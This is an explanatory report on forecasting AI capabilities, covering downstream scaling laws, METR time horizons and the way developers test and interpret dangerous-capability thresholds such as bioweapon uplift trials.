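HumanEval is the set of 164 programming problems on which OpenAI tested Codex, and the other two tests come from BIG-Bench. The paper's abstract gives the error of 0.05%, the best of the four. The forecasts also extended only to a model with 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit, or about 2.6 times the compute, since training data grew in proportion to size. Still, Emoji Movie was a standard example of an emergent ability, and the forecast came within a fifth of the actual success rate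 of 0.26%. An ordinary test could not have supported a forecast nearly that close.

Some tasks improved faster than the formula predicts. Hu and colleagues tested models on eight BIG-Bench tasks that require picking up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, the line on the transformed axes bent towards faster growth as models got larger, so a straight line fitted to small models would have underestimated the scores of large ones. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge the trend.

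A chain of steps that must all succeed cannot explain why improvement speeds up with scale. The researchers prove that if each step follows the formula at its own rate, improvement on the whole task slows with scale, because the slowest-improving step increasingly limits performance. They suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for the task, and that the fastest-improving one eventually determines performance. Curves with two mechanisms fitted the data better than a single line did, but they also have more adjustable parameters, and the researchers call their check of the idea superficial. Each of these tasks had only 20 questions.

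### Forecasting pass rates from compute

OpenAI had made a similar forecast earlier in 2023, in its report on GPT-4. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), the company fitted a power law to smaller models and predicted the average logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval using 1,000 times less compute. Hu and colleagues put the factor at more than 10,000. They also note that OpenAI did not disclose its method and said that some abilities still could not be predicted. Results on individual problems could get worse with scale even as the average improved smoothly.

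A correct forecast of the mean logarithm of pass rates doesn't give the share of problems a model will solve unless the forecaster also knows how pass rates will be spread across problems. For example, if a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, its mean pass rate is 45%, but the mean logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 3%.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues extended this kind of law to pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts:

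$$-\log(\text{pass@}k) = E_0(k) + \frac{C_0(k)}{C^{\alpha(k)}}$$

Here $C$ is training compute, and the floor $E_0$, the factor $C_0$ and the exponent $\alpha$ all depend on $k$, the number of attempts the model gets. The equation was fitted to checkpoints of Pythia models on 128 school maths problems from GSM8K. As $k$ rose, the floor fell from about 2 to 0 and the exponent grew from 0.12 to 0.38, so extra compute seemed to help more when the model had more attempts.

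Taken literally, a floor of 2 means that no amount of compute could raise the pass rate above $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. This limit may only reflect a curve fitted to weak models, so it is a poor guide to what a much larger model can do. With more attempts, the floor disappears and the forecaster no longer has to guess where progress will stop.

To test the forecasts, the researchers hid the results of the checkpoint trained with the most compute and predicted them from checkpoints trained with less. Forecasts based on compute became reliable once the fit included models trained with at least about 1/100 of the target's compute, or about 1/30 when $k$ was 10,000. Forecasts that treated parameters and training tokens as separate inputs matched the results used for the fit more closely, but predicted the target about as well as those based on compute.

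A third version replaced compute with the probability that a model gave to the benchmark's own worked solutions. Its fitted constants were stable even when the models used for fitting were trained with up to 100,000 times less compute than the target model, though on MATH, a harder test, this held only up to about 100 times less. Its forecasts were no more accurate overall, and a developer would also have to forecast the large model's probability, which can't be measured before that model exists.

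### From compute to loss to accuracy

Developers often forecast a test score in two stages. They first predict a loss from compute, then convert that loss into accuracy with a curve fitted to existing models. Meta did this for Llama 3, predicting the loss on the correct option from compute and converting it to accuracy with a sigmoid. A small error in the predicted loss can become a large error in accuracy, as in the 20-token example.

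Krajewski and colleagues compared two-stage forecasts with direct ones on twelve benchmarks, using models with up to 17 billion parameters. Their direct law has the same form as PassUntil's, with compute in place of size:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $Q$ is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. On larger models left out of the fit, the average error was 1.5 percentage points for this law and 4.4 to 4.7 for the two-stage methods. A more flexible direct curve followed the fitted results more closely than the simple law but forecast slightly worse, with an error of 2.0 points, so a good fit to small models is no guarantee of a good forecast.

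These forecasts extended to at most 6.7 times the compute used for fitting, and the researchers left out any model that scored less than 5 points above chance. The method can therefore predict how an ability will grow once smaller models show it, but not when a new ability will appear.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved predictably as the loss on ordinary text fell. On the rest, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to use. They counted a task as predictable only if its scores closely fit a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so a smooth S-shaped rise counted as a failure. The 39% therefore applies to one family of curves, and another family might fit some of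 the same tasks better.

The text used to measure loss also mattered. When the researchers measured loss on the C4 dataset, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a question-answering test, than models trained on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the order reversed, even though the models and their answers were the same.

Krajewski and colleagues avoided much of this trouble by holding the training data and the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. When they trained on C4 alone, scores on maths and programming stayed at chance. A forecast made with one training recipe may therefore be of little use for a model trained with another, and developers often change the recipe between generations.

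A model with a lower loss can still be worse. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes three configurations for a late stage of training. The lower a configuration's final training loss, the worse it did on downstream tests, perhaps because the training data no longer resembled the tests.

Forecasts of the loss can also go wrong, because small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) saw no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. The share of combinations that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Too little tuning therefore tends to hurt the smallest models most, which can make the benefits of scale look larger than they are.

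### When every small model scores zero

All the two-stage methods need some models that succeed at the task, because the relationship between loss and accuracy can't be fitted without them. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hinted Scaling Laws* using Delphi, a series of open models trained with between $3 \times 10^{18}$ and $10^{23}$ FLOPs. They fitted both stages to the smaller models and got a nearly flat line at zero, which missed the largest model's GSM8K score by 16 to 24 percentage points. Adding stronger models from outside the series fixed the second stage, but the largest Delphi model was near the steepest part of the curve, where small errors in predicted loss still caused large errors in predicted accuracy. A developer training the world's strongest model would also have no stronger models to add.

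Their alternative is to make the test easier by degrees. The evaluator shows the model part of a worked solution, such as the first 30%, and asks it to finish. Even weak models score above zero with enough help, and accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help $H$. The researchers fit one surface to all the results, essentially

$$\text{Accuracy} \approx \sigma(\beta_1 \log C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)$$

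with extra terms for a floor and a ceiling, and read off the forecast for a large model at $H = 0$. In this formula, help and compute substitute for each other at a constant rate. A weak model with a large hint therefore provides information about a strong model with none.

Across several model families and three tests, hints cut the median forecast error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. With the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, an ordinary sigmoid predicted nearly 100% on competition maths for a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 12%, while the forecast using hints was off by 3 points. In another experiment, the researchers helped the Delphi models by mixing in the logits of a stronger model that had seen the solution. Forecasts from models trained with at most $10^{20}$ FLOPs then came within 3 points of the 25.9% that the largest model scored on GSM8K with 1,000 times as much compute,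 compared with an error of 13 points for the ordinary method.

Making a test easier with hints helps prediction only if the hints reveal differences between models that the original test misses. If the evaluator gives each model the right answer 30% of the time, every model that used to score 0% now scores 30%, and the results still don't show which is closer to succeeding.

The logit-mixing forecasts also depended on averaging several training runs with different seeds. With one run per model size, the mean error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. All three tests have known solutions, which are harder to obtain for open-ended work, and nobody has yet tried the method on dangerous capabilities.

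### One scale for many tests

Tests also stop being informative at the top, and a forecaster who follows progress over several years has to move from one test to another. The research organisation Epoch AI joins them together in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index treats each model as having a capability $\theta$ and each benchmark as having a difficulty $d$ and a steepness $a$, so that roughly

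$$\text{Expected score} = \sigma(a(\theta - d))$$

Because models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, the fit can place the benchmarks' difficulties on one scale. If most models score much lower on one benchmark than on another, the fit assigns the first a higher difficulty, without anyone setting it by hand. The unit is arbitrary, like a degree of temperature. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

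Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* on November 11, 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the overall index, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. An earlier comparison by Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Astra led in mathematics with 170, but in software engineering it scored 164 against Fable 5.1's 167. The overall index doesn't show that reversal, so it can't replace a test of the particular ability.

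The benchmark's own curve converts an index value back into a test score. This works when existing models' scores are spread between the floor and the ceiling. If every model scores zero, the data show only that the benchmark's difficulty is high, and the index, like the other methods, cannot predict when a larger model will score above zero.

Perfect scores are also a problem, because a sigmoid doesn't reach 100% at any finite capability. They have to be replaced with a slightly lower value, and using 99.9% instead of 99% raises the log-odds by 2.3. Epoch AI changed its statistical method in 2026, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. In November, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reported that the choice of replacement value affects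 the new version. Epoch AI also refits the index as results come in, so published values can shift slightly.

Trends in the index can also change speed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been too low from then on.

### Translating a forecast back into a success rate

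When evaluators can check a task's answers and a model is unlikely to guess them, repeated sampling gives the most direct early warning. It measures the success rate itself, so it needs no conversion from a loss. The number of samples needed is roughly one divided by that rate, so measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 is practical for short programs but not for tasks that take a model hours. Hints extend the method to tasks that a model solves even more rarely, but forecasts based on them assume that help and scale substitute for each other at a steady rate.

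On multiple-choice tests, the log-probability of the correct option is the easiest quantity to forecast, but whether the model answers correctly depends on the gap between that and the log-probability of the most likely wrong option. A developer should therefore track both. Loss on a worked solution is a weaker signal when models come from different families. Van Adrichem and colleagues used it to rank seven models that scored close to zero on competition maths, and the ranking agreed only modestly with the models' true order. On very hard expert questions, ranking by loss did slightly worse than chance.

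Even a good fit on transformed axes leaves wide uncertainty about the success rate. Suppose the largest model tested so far succeeds 0.7% of the time, and the data are compatible with any exponent between 0.25 and 0.35 in PassUntil's formula. The forecast for a model 100 times larger then ranges from 21% to 37%, and a model would need to be between 280 and 2,600 times larger to reach 50%. A developer who has agreed to act at 50% would know that the threshold lies ahead but could misjudge the size by a factor of almost ten, even if the formula is correct. If performance improves faster with scale than the formula predicts, as it did on five of Hu and colleagues' eight tasks, models will reach the threshold at a smaller size than forecast. Because of its random seed, a single large model can also score well above or below a correctly predicted average.

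## How does the chosen success rate change a model's time horizon?

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures capability in human working time, whereas Epoch AI's index uses arbitrary units. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's headline figures use a 50% success rate. At 80%, the same model's horizon is several times shorter. At 99%, it could be anywhere from about 70 to more than 1,000 times shorter, depending on how one assumes success declines as tasks get longer.

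### How METR calculates a horizon

The method comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They used 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which took people anything from a few seconds to about 30 hours. The calculation has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times becomes the task's length. Where nobody succeeded under proper conditions, the researchers estimate it.
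2. The model attempts each task about eight times.
3. The researchers convert every result to a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, they apply a cutoff that represents human performance, so partial progress on the hardest tasks usually counts as 0.
4. They fit a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures.

The curve is

$$p(t) = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

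where $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls with length. The headline figure is $h$ alone. The table shows two invented models that both have a horizon of one hour.

| Task length | Success with $\beta = 1$ | Success with $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% | 99.6% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% |
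| 16 hours | 6% | 0.4% |

The second model is better for someone who needs dependable help with short jobs, while the first is better for long jobs if the user can tolerate many failures.

A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people an hour, not to how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The people METR timed came to each task without background knowledge. On a small set of issues from METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. An hour's work for a contractor could therefore take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes.

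### Moving from 50% to 80%

Solving the curve for the length at which success equals $s$ gives

$$h_s = h\left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper, the horizon was 59 minutes at 50% and about 15 minutes at 80%, which implies a $\beta$ of about 1. The success rate can also change how models rank. According to figures collected by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, xAI's Grok 4 had the longest horizon at 50% before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, at 1 hour 50 minutes. But o3 and Claude 4 Opus had the longest at 80%, at 20 minutes each.

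The trend over time hardly depended on the chosen success rate. Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. Kwa and colleagues fitted a separate $\beta$ for each model, so their method did not force the two doubling times to agree. Using one $\beta$ for all models would force them to agree, because the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons would then be the same for every model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that this simpler version predicted results on unseen tasks better on 11 of 12 measures.

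### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler account of the same data. Suppose a model has a fixed chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then halves with every additional stretch of length $h$, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h} \qquad\qquad h_s = h\,\frac{\ln s}{\ln 0.5}$$

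The 80% horizon is then 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. The 50% horizon is now enough to calculate the horizon at any other success rate.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min |

All three measured horizons are shorter than predicted, so these models fail more often on short tasks than they would at a constant failure rate. The gap grows down the table, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

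Ord has since given up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve. This adds one parameter, $k$:

$$p(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

The failure rate is constant when $k = 1$ and falls as a task goes on when $k$ is below 1. Hamilton's estimate of $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model and close to 0.6 for most, while for people it was about 0.37. On a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon, a model would succeed 0.1% of the time if $k$ were 1 and 6% of the time if $k$ were 0.6. A person with the same 50% horizon would succeed about 20% of the time.

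Hamilton also found that METR's logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull. The two curves are similar in the middle but very different at the ends. The table gives the horizons of a model that completes one-hour tasks half the time.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Weibull, $k = 0.6$ | Logistic, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 hours | 7.4 hours | 9 hours |
| 50% | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
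| 80% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 36 seconds |

In Hamilton's fits, the Weibull curve gave a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data, but he says the data aren't enough to choose between them, so he regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain. METR doesn't report them. Doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and the results would be sensitive to mistakes in the tasks. If a bug made 2% of the tasks impossible, a perfect model would score 98% and have no 99% horizon.

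### Half of the tasks, or half of the time?

Ord describes the failure rate as declining while a task goes on, but the data compare success on short and long tasks and don't record when a model goes wrong. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model's failure rate stays constant during each task, but its 50% horizon is 10 minutes on half of the tasks and 10 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 74% on ten-minute tasks, 47% on one-hour tasks and 25% on ten-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that matched the one-hour figure would predict less than 0.1% success on ten-hour tasks.

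Real tasks do differ this much. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each task, it would solve 98% of them at least once in six attempts, but it solved only about two thirds.

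Nguyen and Fithian found the same thing across 26 models and 228 tasks. If success depended only on the model and the length of the task, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. A 50% horizon therefore mostly reflects which tasks a model can do, and only partly how dependably it does any one of them. Testing a model on a particular job is a better way to find out whether it will do that job.

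### From accuracy per step to length

The constant-failure model has a counterpart in steps instead of minutes. Setting $p^L$, the success rate for $L$ independent steps with accuracy $p$, equal to the chosen success rate $s$ and solving for $L$ gives the horizon in steps:

$$L_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p} \approx \frac{\ln(1/s)}{1-p}$$

The approximation holds when $p$ is close to 1.

| Accuracy per step | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
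|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 steps | 2.1 steps | 0.1 steps |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

At any success rate, the horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate, so raising the accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the horizon ten times as long.

Accuracy didn't stay constant in the running-total task that Sinha and colleagues used. Models that were almost perfect on the first turn had horizons of less than 15 turns, while a model with a constant accuracy of only 95.5% would have a horizon of 15 turns. A horizon estimated from single-step accuracy can therefore be more than four times the actual one.

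In that experiment the failure rate rose as the task went on, whereas in Hamilton's fits it falls with task length. The two findings are compatible because the researchers followed the same running-total task from beginning to end, with every turn about equally hard, while METR's long tasks are different tasks from its short ones. METR's tasks also let a model notice and fix its mistakes. If a model with 99% accuracy per step repairs nine out of ten of its errors before they do damage, only 0.1% of its steps cause failure, and its 50% horizon is 693 steps.

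Some evidence suggests that this kind of recovery improved. Kwa and colleagues labelled the causes of 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from 2023 and 32 by OpenAI's later o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed in 12 runs, and o1 did so in 2. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. o1's failures also came from harder tasks, so the two sets are not fully comparable.

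### Is a doubling always the same size?

METR's chart has a logarithmic vertical axis, so going from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much room as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian asked whether the two steps are equally hard. They estimated each task's difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures across models, then plotted it against human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time overall, but it was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do the shortest tasks in that range can do most of the longest ones, so its horizon can grow tenfold with little improvement. Adjusting for this substantially changed the horizons of models that fell between 2 and 15 minutes, in some cases moving them outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

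Errors in human completion times can also distort the trend. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the horizon seemed to double about every 70 days, compared with 104 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. The task lengths in SWE-bench Verified are annotators' estimates, which were too short for the easiest issues. This made the weaker models' horizons too short, so progress looked faster than it was.

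*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalyzes the human timings in METR's data. It reports that accounting for failed human attempts lengthens the horizons by 28% to 47%, since the average of successful attempts leaves out the people who found the task hardest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all task lengths equally shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time more. This could happen if METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

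### When a model outgrows the tasks

To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate crosses 50%, evaluators need tasks both shorter and longer than that length. By early 2026 they were running short of the longer ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A few weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

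Longer tasks are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars, not including the work of designing them.

METR built a harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on November 20 that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. At that doubling rate, the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 spans about 13 months of progress.

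The 27-hour time horizon doesn't extend to work that is hard to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The 2025 paper found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of a given length, such as those with limited resources or a changing environment. Each such feature lowered success by about 8 percentage points, though performance improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks.

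### Sudden ability or steady reliability?

Under the constant-failure model, a horizon that grows from one hour to 27 in twenty months means that the chance of failure per minute of human work fell from about 1.2% to 0.04% (leaving aside the change of tasks), though the growth looks like a leap when plotted in hours. Success on tasks of a fixed length can also rise gradually. With a $\beta$ of 1, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 11% of eight-hour tasks, and successive doublings of the horizon raise this to 20%, 33%, 50%, 67% and 80%.

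Two findings suggest that models became more reliable at every length, rather than gaining a separate ability to do long tasks. The 50% and 80% horizons grew at the same pace up to early 2025, and in Hamilton's fits, $k$ changed little between older and newer models while the overall failure rate fell. Claude Opus 4.5 is a partial exception. Its 50% horizon was very long for its time, but its 80% horizon was only average, and Ord could not explain the discrepancy.

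However, steady growth in the horizon doesn't rule out sudden changes on individual tasks. Models tend to pass a given task every time or fail it every time, so many tasks may switch from failing to passing within a generation or two. If the switches happen at different times, the average across tasks will still rise smoothly. A single horizon per model can't show these switches, but testing closely spaced models or checkpoints on the same tasks could.

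The doubling time has fallen from about seven months to 3.6. Part of that drop could come from using human completion time as the scale for difficulty. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising with the logarithm of time beyond the old tasks, and another stretch where it barely rises would make horizons grow faster even if models didn't improve faster. But progress has also sped up on Epoch AI's index, which doesn't use human times, so the scale is unlikely to explain all of the acceleration.

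## How do developers decide that a model has reached a dangerous capability threshold?

Time horizons and other scores matter most when a developer has agreed to act on them. Three companies have published frameworks for doing so: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three describe their most important thresholds in words. Staff must then choose tests for the capabilities described, decide what score would be worrying, and interpret the results.

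### From words to a test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows how much a threshold's wording leaves open to interpretation. Its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns attacks at least as damaging as COVID-19. A model crosses it if it enables a well-resourced team to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes clarify that the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, that there might be hundreds of such specialists, and that "otherwise" means in a world with no AI models better than those of 2023. No company can test this directly, because that would mean building the weapon, so it has to use a substitute, such as having experts plan a harmless project of similar difficulty.

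The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and it also requires safeguards during development for a model with Critical capability. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders, recommends which safeguards to use. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets a lower alert threshold for the tests meant to warn that a model is nearing them.

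The companies also differ in what they count as dangerous. All three have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The Critical level includes producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. Anthropic's threshold is a doubled rate of progress. If progress at both companies doubled, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold, while OpenAI would be well short of the fivefold speedup in its Critical level.

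Even "doubled" is ambiguous unless the scale is specified. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling that rate of progress would mean a factor of about 81, which is two such years of progress in one. This doubles the slope on a logarithmic axis, but someone who read "double" on a linear axis would expect a factor of 18.

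### Ruling out, ruling in and early warning

A rule-out test is one that nearly every dangerous model would pass, so failing it is good evidence of safety. For example, a model that cannot answer textbook questions on virology is unlikely to guide someone through making a virus. Passing is weak evidence of danger, since many harmless models would pass too.

A rule-in test is so demanding that hardly any safe model would pass. A model that breaks into a well-defended network without help clearly has a dangerous capability. Failing such a test is weak evidence of safety, because the model may have failed for a reason that wouldn't stop an attacker.

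Suppose a developer starts with a 20% belief that a model is dangerous. The pass rates below are invented.

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-out | 95% | 40% | 37% | 2% |
| Rule-in | 30% | 1% | 88% | 15% |

An early-warning score marks a level below the dangerous one, so that the developer has time to prepare. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the Critical Capability Level. Similarly, OpenAI investigates further when a model reaches an "indicator" score on automated tests.

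The gap between the warning threshold and the dangerous level of capability depends on how fast models improve between tests. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. The company dropped this requirement a year later. It admitted that some of its tests had not been designed to establish the buffer and that it could not predict buffers with confidence. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed the possibility of sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its argument about misalignment.

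### Claude Opus 4 and the five-times cutoff

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 protections, including filters meant to block help with biological weapons and tighter security for the model's parameters. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require these protections, though it hadn't concluded that it was.

One of the main pieces of evidence was an uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people with a task. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the other group also had Claude without its safeguards. Graders gave the control group's plans an average of 25% and the plans written with Opus 4 an average of 63%, each with a margin of 13 points. Anthropic reported this as an uplift of 2.53 times. It judged that an uplift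 of five times would bring significant additional risk and that 2.8 times or less would bring minimal risk.

The uplift of 2.53 times was below the lower cutoff, which should have ruled the danger out, but Anthropic decided that it was too close to the cutoff to do so. The margins of error support that decision. With a control score of 12%, the same 63% would be an uplift of 5.3 times, and with a control score of 38% it would be 1.7 times.

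The upper cutoff, an uplift of five times, is impossible to reach once the control group scores above 20%, because no score can exceed 100%. The control group in this trial scored 25%, so the trial could not have shown the model to be dangerous by this standard. Even if every assisted participant had written a perfect plan, the uplift would have been only four times.

Other ways of comparing the two groups give other impressions.

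| Control group | Assisted group | Ratio | Difference | Odds ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 5.0 | 8 points | 5.4 | 50 |
| 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 30 points | 4.0 | 5 |
| 25% | 63% | 2.5 | 38 points | 5.1 | 4 |
| 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 40 points | 9.0 | 2 |

The odds ratio divides the assisted group's odds of success by the control group's. It has no upper limit, and the Opus 4 result would have exceeded five on this measure, though the odds are only a rough analogy because the trial's scores were grades for plans rather than success rates. The first row has the highest ratio but the smallest difference. If the percentages were chances of success and 1,000 people made an attempt, the model would add 80 successes in the first row and 400 in the last.

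A ratio also shrinks when the control group improves, even if the model doesn't change. If better public information raises the control score from 10% to 30%, the uplift for assisted plans that score 60% falls from six times to two. Anthropic and OpenAI both prevent this by fixing the baseline, Anthropic to a world with only 2023's models and OpenAI to 2024. In an actual trial, the control score can still rise if the participants learn from newer tools.

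OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. As a precaution, it treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, though it had no definitive evidence that a novice could use the agent to cause severe harm.

### A biology exercise without a pass mark

Anthropic treats several models as having crossed its lower threshold, so its tests now focus on whether a model can replace rare experts. In April 2026, Anthropic described two uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and the other on a catastrophic biology scenario. It also described separate automated tests for the lower and higher thresholds.

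For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, the company ran an exercise with two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Participants had 16 hours to produce a report with the model's help, and experts graded the reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results:

- Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.
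- Of the 16 participants in each scenario, 13 in the bacteriophage one and 14 in the rare-earth one said they could not have finished in time without the model.
- No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

The effect is large when measured by time saved. Doing 15 days of work in 16 hours (two working days) is a speed-up of 7.5 times, up from 4.2 for Opus 5.5. But the model is far from producing a workable plan when measured by feasibility. Anthropic gave more weight to feasibility, noted that the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered, and concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold.

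This is a reasonable reading, because saving weeks on a plan that wouldn't work is not the same as replacing a leading specialist. But without a control group, both the graders' time estimate and the participants' answers depend on imagining how long the work would otherwise take.

Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews most major system cards, agrees with the conclusion but objects that Anthropic didn't specify what result would have changed it, so it's unclear whether a feasibility score of 5 would have been enough. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden advance before it happened, since each model improves a little on the last and no single step seems to matter.

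Automated tests might provide a firmer cutoff, but they are hard to keep current. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the higher threshold, though it acknowledged some uncertainty. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the decision, found that Anthropic's newest automated test for that threshold was an RNA sequence design task from May 2026, three months and several models before the decision.

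### Cyber tests and the token budget

Cyber tests have clearer outcomes than biology tests, because an attack on a test network either works or doesn't. But the result depends heavily on how long the model is allowed to keep trying. Evaluators usually set this limit in tokens, counting everything the model reads and writes during an attempt.

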